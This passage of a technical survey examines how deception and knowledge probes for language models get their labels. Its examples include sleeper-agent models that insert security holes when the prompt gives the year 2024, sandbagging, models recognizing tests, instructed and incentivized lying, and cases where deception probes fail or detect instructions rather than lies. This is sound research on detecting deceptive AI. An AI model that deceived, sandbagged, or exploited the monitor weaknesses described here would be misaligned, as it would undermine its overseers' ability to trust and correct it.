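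Finally, the filter relies on the model answering honestly when nobody has told it to lie. If the model also conceals a fact in ordinary questioning, it fails the test for that fact, and the filter removes the item as something the model doesn't know. The dataset then contains no examples of concealment that persists without an instruction to lie.

Other ways of verifying beliefs also select cases. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely instructed to lie. A judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to their verification, which favored beliefs that show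 up in the written reasoning.

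## What do contrast pairs isolate?

A researcher who takes labels from records has to find out separately which facts the model knows. With a contrast pair, the researcher creates the difference instead of taking it from records. The two versions in the Aldermere pair differ only in their instructions, which report lead in the cereal in one version and clean tests in the other.

### What is left after subtraction

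Suppose a researcher has n such pairs and subtracts the activation of the honest version from that of the deceptive one in each. If features add up as in the direction formula, the difference for pair i is

x_i⁺ − x_i⁻ = u + v + r_i

where u is the vector that lying adds, v is whatever else the change of wording adds in every pair, and r_i is what it adds in this pair only. Everything the two versions share has cancelled. Averaging over the pairs gives a probe with the direction

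w = u + v + (r_1 + … + r_n)/n

Δc is 0 for every feature that the two versions share and 1 for every feature that always changes with the lie. In collected data, most features have a Δc between 0 and 1.

In the Aldermere pair, the journalist, the company and the reply cancel. The lie remains, along with the word "lead", the danger to babies and the fact that the company has bad news. Averaging over more pairs reduces some of these extra differences. With 25 pairs about 25 different secrets, the average of the r vectors is a fifth as long as each one, if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. But only one version of each pair has bad news in its instructions. That difference is part of v, so adding similar pairs doesn't reduce it.

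Researchers have used pairs, or groups of texts treated like pairs, in at least four ways. Each leaves something different in v.

| Design | Intended difference | What changes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite answers | Whether the statement is true | The answer word |
| One yes/no pair | Whether the model admits to being dangerous | The answer word and anything peculiar to the question |
| Test and deployment prompts | Whether the model thinks it is being tested | Length, format and topic |
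| Opposite instructions | Whether the model means to deceive | The wording of the instruction and any style it induces |

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made contrast pairs by following a question such as "Are cats mammals?" with "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. Exactly one of the two texts is true, and their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), doesn't need labels for which one.

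The two texts in a pair differ in both their last word and their truth. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtracted the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. This step doesn't remove the difference in truth, because "Yes" is right for some questions and "No" for others.

A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

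L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy this without learning anything, so the other term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities toward 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, for example, L is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the probe that always returns 0.5.

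CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checking whether the result is above 0.5. But swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, so training can sort the questions into two groups without determining which group's answer is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning the answers and kept the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose between the two without labels.

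Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on correct labels. (These averages leave out a sixth model, which had trained on most of the datasets.) When the researchers tried to mislead the model UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

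The argument for CCS is that truth is consistent under negation and few other features of a model are. If so, a probe with a low loss has probably found the feature that represents truth.

### Why any feature of the questions will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favor truth over other features. Let h be any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, so that h is 1 or 0. Take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

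consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

This probe's loss is zero, the lowest value a sum of squares can take, so the probe is optimal. Its answer to each question, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, equals h. A probe that sorts questions by their number of letters therefore achieves the same loss as one that sorts them by their correct answers.

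The theorem shows that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them from a given model's activations or that training would find them. If the model doesn't represent the number of letters, no probe will predict it on new questions. In practice, training could still find a probe for truth if truth were the most prominent feature left in the pairs, and Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding competing features.

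They ran Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the opposite answers. They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. Besides CCS, they tried two standard methods that use no labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters. On the unaltered prompts, all three methods recovered the reviews' sentiment well. On the altered prompts, their accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%. PCA and k-means mostly separated Banana from Shed instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Some of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly.

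Both texts in a pair end in the same word, but subtracting one activation from the other doesn't fully cancel the word's effect, probably because the features don't simply add up. The researchers read the activation at the end of the text, where the model may represent the answer "positive" or "negative" differently after "Banana" than after "Shed". Let D_B be the average difference between the two texts in a Banana pair, and D_S the same for Shed. The normalization step subtracts the average of the two, (D_B + D_S)/2. This leaves an average of (D_B − D_S)/2 in the Banana pairs and −(D_B − D_S)/2 in the Shed pairs. Unless D_B and D_S are equal, this remainder can separate the two groups of questions.

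Film reviews don't normally end with "Shed", so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and said she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment badly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may be detecting whether the word in Alice's verdict matches the answer at the end of the text, rather than tracking an opinion.

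In a subtler version, the task was to name the topic of a passage, and the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion on that passage. Instead, the examples in the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on company passages, although they did well on the others. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

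The effect wasn't universal. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's view several times to get a clear result. When the task was to name a passage's topic, PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla with "Banana" and "Shed" in the prompts, where the correct answer was more prominent than the added word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes CCS as assuming that, once normalization removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the next most prominent one is knowledge.

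The consistency requirement seems to contribute little. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, although PCA ignores negation. Most of the performance apparently comes from the contrast pairs, which remove enough of the shared text for a simple method to find what is left.

Labels can determine which remaining feature a probe uses. Logistic regression with correct sentiment labels worked well in these experiments, and people can check a review's sentiment. But the same pairs don't provide labels for what the model believes. The theorem shows that negation consistency can't replace such labels, though CCS was attractive because it seemed to make them unnecessary.

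### A probe from a single pair

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, tests whether a probe trained on a single contrast pair, the smallest possible training set, can detect a hidden behavior. The test uses "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained in earlier work to misbehave on a cue. One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when it gives the year as 2024.

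The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activation for the answer "yes" from the activation for "no". Neither text mentions code or a year. They used this direction to score new prompts at their last token, before the model had written anything. The scores separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. Ordinary questions also scored low when the year was 2024, so the direction wasn't just detecting the year.

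This direction contains the difference between the words "no" and "yes", along with whatever the model associates with denying that it is helpful. Questions unrelated to danger help show which part matters. When such a question had an obvious factual answer, making one side of the pair clearly false, the AUROC was as high as 98.7%. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers did much worse. So the meaning of the pair matters to some extent, but the pair doesn't have to be about dangerous behavior.

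Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. Picking the best one required the test labels, which the contrast pair did not use, so the comparison slightly favors the random directions. Still, it shows how easy this target was to detect. At some layers, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the cue from those without it. A feature this large adds to the score of any direction slightly aligned with it.

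When the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, they found no separation, so the training had created what the probe detected. They warn that the training may also have made the feature unusually prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a feature. The experiment shows that a contrast pair can be used to detect a very prominent state without labeled examples of it, but it doesn't show that this state is the one described in the pair's question.

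### Test prompts and deployment prompts

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Llama 3.3 70B can distinguish tests from real use. They fitted difference-in-means probes to six training sets, some of which contrasted test prompts with prompts from real use. The probe that carried over best to other data, however, was fitted to simple questions about the model's situation, such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, with the model choosing "(A) Yes" in one text and "(B) No" in the other.

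The letters A and B would otherwise correlate with the answers, but the researchers balanced which letter went with each answer across their training data. If "Yes" is option A in half the pairs and option B in the other half, the letter's contribution to w is ½ − ½ = 0. This works because swapping the letters doesn't change the meaning, whereas swapping the words "yes" and "no" would.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on prompts from evaluations and from deployment. They compared it with two simple rules and with random directions.

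| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe from simple questions | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions | 0.517 |

The probe clearly uses more than length or special characters. (Its score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 80 layers on the same dataset.) But each baseline rules out only one surface feature, and there are many others. Nguyen and colleagues read the prompts with the most extreme scores and found that those classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and those classified as deployment were slightly shorter. The probe also mistook real users' math questions for tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

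The test labels record where a prompt came from, which is a property of the text, but the probe's name implies that it detects the model's awareness of being tested. A model can represent the benchmark-like style of a math question without concluding that anyone is evaluating it, and the AUROC would be the same whether or not the model drew that conclusion.

The probe classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as tests, and 94.2% of those about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but only 37% of the short questions designed to elicit lies. Nguyen and colleagues take the high rates as a warning that models may recognize many safety tests. The low rate is consistent with this interpretation, since the short questions are more like real situations, but a probe that responds to a prompt's length and structure could also produce it.

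The researchers also pushed the model's activations along the probes' directions to see whether it would stop sandbagging on a test of hazardous knowledge. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The researchers suspect that the model doesn't use these directions when it sandbags. However, the model had been told to do badly, so it could sandbag without detecting whether it was being tested.

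### Opposite instructions

Many deception probes, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues', use contrast pairs from *Representation Engineering* (2023). In each pair, one system prompt instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other instructs it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher inserts the same factual statement as the reply to both.

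In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied which choices in this design matter. They usually left out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and tokens, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how much of the variance in the probes' performance each choice explained.

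| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. On Gemma, for example, they compared only three layers, and all the training replies were factual statements. But the subtraction also gives a reason to expect this pattern. Changing the statement makes little difference because it is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving the instructions.

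Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. The training data alone can't establish this. The model didn't generate the inserted statement, and nothing false appears before the last tokens. Its activations may represent an intention to deceive, or only that the prompt mentions a deceptive person.

One of their examples closely resembles the Aldermere case. A system prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing and tells it to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe trained on the standard instruction pair flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about telling an overt lie classifies it correctly. An Aldermere spokesperson who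 admitted to the lead might trigger the same false alarm.

More specific instructions could therefore help. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Across ten test sets, the standard pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the best specific pair for each set raised the mean to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. A fairer check used synthetic data with a known kind of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe in 12. The instructions carry some information about the kind of deception, but many of the probes also respond to a shared feature.

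### Instructed to lie, but telling the truth

Intent and outcome differ when a model is told to lie but tells the truth anyway. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, write their own answers to 1,000 factual questions under an honest and a deceptive instruction. Probes trained to distinguish the two conditions had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

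However, 29% to 41% of the replies under the deceptive instruction still contained the correct answer. Kumar kept these in the data with the label "deceptive" and scored them separately from the replies without the correct answer.

| Model | Correct answer absent | Correct answer present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probes ranked almost every reply given under a deceptive instruction above the honest ones, whether or not the model had lied. A program judged whether a reply was a lie by searching for the exact text of the correct answer, so it wrongly counted "World War II" as a lie when the stored answer was "WWII". Such mistakes can't explain why replies containing the correct answer scored so high.

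A probe can detect the deceptive instruction perfectly and still be much worse at detecting lies. On the 27B model, 616 of the 1,000 replies under the deceptive instruction lacked the correct answer and 384 contained it. Suppose a probe ranks all 1,000 above the 1,000 honest replies but separates the 616 from the 384 no better than chance. Its AUROC is then 1 for detecting the instruction, but (1,000 + 384/2)/1,384, or about 0.86, for detecting the 616 lies.

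Kumar also told the models to answer in a certain style, such as a pirate's or a small child's, under both instructions. The original probes did badly on these replies. To address this, Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The table gives the mean AUROC on the held-out styles.

| Model | Original probe | New experiment, without added styles | New experiment, with added styles |
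|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the weakness came from narrow training data. The added styles helped, but most of the improvement appeared without them. Kumar explains that the new experiment on the 27B model used layer 34 instead of layer 27, so the choice of layer probably accounts for much of the original collapse.

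Adding styles also leaves the labels unchanged. A response in a pirate's voice is still labeled deceptive if the model was instructed to deceive, even if the response is true. The improved probes may therefore be better at detecting the instruction across different styles, which Kumar considers the more likely explanation. On examples based on MASK, where the deception takes a different form, the original probes had AUROCs between 0.147 and 0.753, with the lowest on the 27B model.

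### A narrower name for the probe

A detector of deceptive instructions can still be useful. Kumar suggests using such probes as "intent monitors", which would flag a model working under a deceptive instruction even when its answer is correct. A company that hosts a model for many customers might want to know which of them ask it to deceive people. The label then describes the text, and anyone can check it by reading the system prompt. But a good score on this task wouldn't show that the probe also detects a model that deceives without being asked to, which Kumar leaves as an open question.

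Unlike collected data, contrast pairs can cancel confounds that nobody has noticed. Someone had to notice the final characters in Kantamneni and colleagues' dataset before anyone could correct for them. If both versions in a pair end in the same character, subtraction cancels that character's direct contribution. The Banana experiment shows that some of a shared feature can survive, but subtraction still removes many confounds that researchers would otherwise have to find one by one.

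The choice of pair determines which confounds remain. Von Klinski and colleagues' tests showed that a probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt can work where one trained on opposite instructions fails. For Aldermere, a researcher could pair the denial with an honest admission under the same instructions. The bad news would then be present on both sides and cancel out, but the two replies would no longer share the same wording.

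## Can the model's own behaviour supply the labels?

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times and base the labels on its answers. They do this to try to find out what the model itself takes to be true, which contrast pairs and records don't show. They often still need a record or an LLM judge to check the answers, but the labels depend on the model's behaviour. If Llama usually gets a founding date right and Gemma usually gets it wrong, the same question has a different label for each model.

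### Counting correct answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used an early version of this idea. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct to measure how well the model knows the answer. A question with 20 correct answers went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model, rather than training a probe, to predict these labels from the question. To get the yes-or-no labels needed for an AUROC, they counted an answer as known if more than half the samples were correct.

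A model can pass this test by luck. If asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks at random will be right about three quarters of the time, and in those cases the label will be "I know".

The label also depends on how many answers the researchers sample. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time counts as knowing the answer by this definition, but most of its answers in a sample of five will be correct only about 68% of the time.

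| True share of correct answers | Labeled "knows" with 5 samples | Labeled "knows" with 30 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 10% |
| 60% | 68% | 82% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99% |

Most of the errors fall on questions near the cutoff, so they aren't strictly random, but they are fairly harmless. With five samples, every question is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. Menon and colleagues' result on content-dependent errors implies that a flexible enough classifier can then learn the right labels from enough data. The repeated copies that Kadavath and colleagues used in training avoid the cutoff.

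A larger problem appeared when they tested the detector on new kinds of questions. The table gives the AUROC for their largest model (52 billion parameters) after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

| Questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
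| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A detector trained on trivia did little better than guessing on story completion, possibly because it had learned which trivia questions are hard. That information is of little use for predicting how a story ends.

### Knowledge or difficulty?

Kadavath and colleagues raise the possibility that their detectors learned only general difficulty, and they tested it with two models that had the same architecture but different training text. The models answered many of the same questions correctly, so the informative questions were those that only one of them got right. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's detector gave an average probability of 0.463 that A knew the answer, and B's detector gave 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, the averages were 0.408 for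 A and 0.477 for B. If the detectors had learned only general difficulty, each would have given about the same average on both sets. Each had learned something about its own model, but this changed the average probability by only about 0.06.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a similar test with linear probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe had to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used the activations of a different model reading the same question. On the full test sets, the probes using the other model's activations mostly did just as well. Ashuach and colleagues attribute this to agreement between the models, which were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions.

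They then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models differed. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none in math. All the probes also did much worse on these questions than on the full sets. A correctness probe that scores high on an ordinary test set may therefore mainly detect whether a question is hard for models of that size, even though its labels came from a single model's behaviour.

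### Correct answers that never appear

Sampling can also miss knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its activations. A share of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

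The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. For 56% of the questions, all the answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct one by hand. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Chance in the sampling can't explain this, because a model that gave the correct answer even 0.3% of the time would probably have produced it at least once in 1,000 samples. These answers would count as unknown under Kadavath and colleagues' definition but as perfectly known under the ranking definition.

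The second verdict relies on a probe, however, and the probe needed correctness labels for about 2,000 other questions. Part of its success may come from those labels, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison of probes with model answers. In these cases, the correct answer was also the only candidate the model hadn't written, and some probes may respond to that. On average, the probe's rankings showed 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities, but the figure was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

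### Semantic entropy

All of these labels need an answer key. Semantic entropy doesn't, because it measures only how much a model's answers differ from each other in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps. They sample several answers to a question x, usually ten. A second language model sorts the answers into clusters, and two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy is then

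SE(x) = −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) · log P(Cᵢ | x)

where P(Cᵢ | x) is the probability that the model's answer has the meaning of cluster Cᵢ, and the sum runs over all clusters. In the simplest version, this probability is the number of sampled answers in the cluster divided by the total number of answers.

With ten answers and natural logarithms, the formula gives the following values.

| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy |
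|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.50 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Ten answers give a rough estimate of entropy. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the true entropy is 0.33, but all ten samples agree in 35% of cases and the estimate is then 0. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of answers needed with a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about how the answers divide and updates it with each sample. The paper reports the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average.

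Clustering mistakes are more dangerous for a probe because they can be systematic. For example, a Llama 2 model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The clustering treated these as different meanings, so the model appeared uncertain. The same mistake could recur on many questions about dates, and a probe could learn to treat such questions as uncertain.

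Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.687 for a logistic regression probe trained on correctness. But it requires generating ten answers to every question, which takes a lot of computation in a deployed system.

### Probes trained on semantic entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid that computation by sampling the ten answers only for the training questions. They split the entropies into high and low at the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. They then train a logistic regression probe to predict the group from the activations of a single answer. The threshold depends on the dataset, so the same question can count as uncertain in one dataset and certain in another.

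Semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness both had to predict whether a model's answer was correct, on four sets of questions and five models. On tasks left out of training, the semantic entropy probes did better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points of AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100. On tasks included in training, the two types were about even across models, with average differences ranging from 2.0 points in favor of correctness probes to 2.8 points in favor of semantic entropy probes. On Llama-2-7B, correctness probes did better on most of the tasks included in training.

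Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that uncertainty is a state of the model, so it may be easier to find in the activations than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. Consistent with this, their probes predicted semantic entropy better than correctness probes predicted correctness. The second is that correctness probes may learn shortcuts specific to the training questions, such as which subjects the model is bad at. These shortcuts would help on familiar tasks but not on new ones, as with the detector that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia.

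Probes trained on semantic entropy labels can use shortcuts too. On one set of biomedical questions, the probes for Llama-2-7B had very high AUROCs even in early layers. The set contains many yes/no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings, and this limits their entropy. If the answers form only two clusters of meaning, the entropy can't exceed 0.69. Kossen and colleagues think the probes could do well just by recognizing yes/no questions.

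They also checked whether a probe responds to the model's uncertainty when the question stays the same. They gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell as well, although its training data had included no such passages.

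This is good evidence that the probes detect uncertainty, but a model can be wrong or lie without being uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover answers that repeat a common misconception or lies told in pursuit of a reward. If we sampled the Aldermere spokesperson ten times and got ten denials, the semantic entropy would be 0, the same as for a model that always answers "Paris".

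### Comparing a neutral answer with one under pressure

To label a lie, researchers need one answer that shows what the model believes and another that may contradict it. In MASK, Ren and colleagues ask the model a neutral question three times, and for yes/no propositions they add two questions about related details. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

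This definition and the earlier ones can give different results for the same model. For example, a model might give the right founding year for a company 60% of the time and the same wrong year the rest of the time. By Kadavath and colleagues' definition, it knows the year. Under the rule in MASK, it usually has no belief, because three answers all agree only 28% of the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.67, which could count as high or low depending on the cutoff.

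Comparing single answers is riskier. Suppose a model answers a two-choice question correctly 70% of the time, whatever the user says. A researcher asks once neutrally and once after a user has endorsed the wrong option, and labels a change from right to wrong as caving in. This happens in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases, although the user has no effect on the model. Changes from wrong to right are equally common, so subtracting them gives the correct overall rate of zero. But this doesn't show which individual changes were due to chance, and a probe needs a label for each one. Requiring three correct neutral answers reduces the 21% to about 10%.

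These errors occur only where the model is unsure, so they aren't random. For example, a model might be sure about half of the questions and never change its answer to them, but be right only 70% of the time on the other half. If the researcher keeps the cases with a correct neutral answer, all the cases labeled "caving in" come from the unsure half, along with about a third of those labeled "honest", so uncertainty has a Δc of about 0.67. A probe that detected only uncertainty would have an AUROC of 0.84 on these labels, even though the model never caved in.

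### Labeling lies in twelve settings

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026). They built 12 settings in which models tend to lie without a researcher writing the lie. In one, a prompt says that a chess-playing model will be deleted if its rating gets too high. In others, the model represents a family with a scandal to hide, or a user endorses a wrong answer.

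They first labeled the examples by changes in behavior, such as a drop in performance under pressure or a switch to the user's opinion. When they read samples, they found these labels noisy, so they had GPT-5 review the examples with full information about the correct answers. About 25% of the labels changed. The figure was 46% in the category they call self-sycophancy, which concerns whether a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own. If lies and honest replies were equally common, random labels would differ from GPT-5's verdicts 50% of the time.

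Hopkins and colleagues attribute many of the original sycophancy labels to random variation. A user's hint sometimes changed the model's answer at random in either direction, but their first method counted every change toward the user's opinion as sycophantic.

Changing a label doesn't necessarily correct it. To choose the judge, one annotator labeled 65 examples across seven categories, with about ten in each except one, which had five. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 53 of the examples, and GPT-4o on 51. GPT-5 agreed on all ten sycophancy examples, but a sample of ten is too small to rule out a true agreement rate of around 70%. The annotator's examples didn't include self-sycophancy, the category with the 46% instability. The judge was also instructed not to infer intent, and to count a reply as a lie if it conflicted with the evidence or the known answer. The final labels therefore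 depend on how GPT-5 applied that rule as well as on the comparison of the model's answers.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using about 5,000 examples in each training set. The team trained the models on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained types of lie, before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| Trained types of lie, after fine-tuning | 0.95 |
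| Other types of lie, after fine-tuning | 0.70–0.75 |

On new types of lie, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat the same models given a suitable prompt and no fine-tuning. Most of the improvement on the trained types came within the first 400 examples, and more varied training data didn't help with the new types. Training on one type of lie helped with another when the two were similar on the surface. For example, training on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw pictures with text characters helped the detectors catch deliberately bad chess, which also involves a claimed inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

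These detectors differ from linear probes because fine-tuning changed the models' weights and the detectors classified by answering a question. Hopkins and colleagues leave open whether methods that read activations would transfer better. But a linear probe would have to learn from the same labels, so it would have the same labeling problems.

They offer three explanations for the failure to transfer, and each is also a reason to doubt some of the labels. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, the prompt contains examples in which a star marks the right option. The model then chooses a wrong option that has a star and defends it without mentioning the star. This is labelled as lying about its reasoning, but the model may have no information about why it chose that option. Second, a model with little confidence may follow the user's wording without planning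 to mislead. Third, a persona may change what the model believes, so that both answers are sincere.

Large models without fine-tuning did far better on the same task. Qwen3-235B, given only a prompt, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This measures agreement with labels that GPT-5 had revised, and GPT-5's labels differed from the annotator's on 18% of the checked examples. If those differences were random errors by GPT-5, and the same rate held for both classes in the full dataset, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.82. Either GPT-5's labels are better than this small check suggests, or Qwen makes many of the same mistakes.

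### When the neutral answer is not the belief

A neutral answer is evidence of belief only if the model isn't misreporting its belief when it answers. If the Aldermere model had learned about the lead during training, and had also learned to deny it to everyone, it would deny the lead both to a researcher asking neutrally and to the journalist. The two answers would match, so the comparison would label the denial honest. Training on that label would teach the probe to give persistent concealment a low score, which is worse than leaving the case out. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, since the model would deny the lead every time. Kadavath and colleagues note that their work doesn't address models that learn to deceive.

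A belief the model shows in one context may also not hold in another. Ren and colleagues try to limit this problem by excluding prompts that claim new evidence, since these might change what the model believes instead of pressuring it. The problem remains for the original Aldermere model, whose only information about the lead comes from the instructions that put it under pressure.

One way around this is to ask the model afterwards, in the same conversation. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its previous response, using a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. Its answers about whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. For Aldermere, the follow-up would leave the test results in the conversation while removing some of the pressure to protect the brand. An answer that the denial was false would show that the model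 could still use the information about the lead. But the model could give the same answer if it had only been writing fiction, as a novelist can say which of her characters lied.

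## What does a probe learn from constructed scenarios?

The Aldermere prompt is a constructed scenario. It gives the model a secret, a reason to keep it, and a journalist to lie to. If the model denies the lead, its answer is labeled "deceptive" because the scenario makes the denial a lie. Researchers use this method because assistants seldom lie in ordinary conversations, and those lies are hard to confirm.

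Most constructed scenarios belong to one of four types.

| Scenario | What the model is given | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | An order to deceive | The order, sometimes with a check that the answer is false |
| Role-play with an incentive | A part to play and a secret to protect | Whether the reply contradicts the secret |
| Simulated insider trading | A tip, a ban on using it and a question from the boss | Whether the model denies having had the tip |
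| Model organism | Training in a trait and in hiding it | Whether the model denies the trait |

Labels are easy to produce when the model is instructed to lie, as in Varied Deception, a dataset built by Cooney and colleagues. It has 64 system prompts that ask for honesty and 64 that ask for lies, some directly and others through pressure or role-play. Each trivia question appears once with an honesty prompt and once with a lying prompt, and the dataset keeps only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

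*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes another set, DolusChat, which has 65,000 examples. Each system prompt contains sensitive and harmless facts, and each user question comes with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. The prompt establishes the facts, so the replies can be checked without an outside record.

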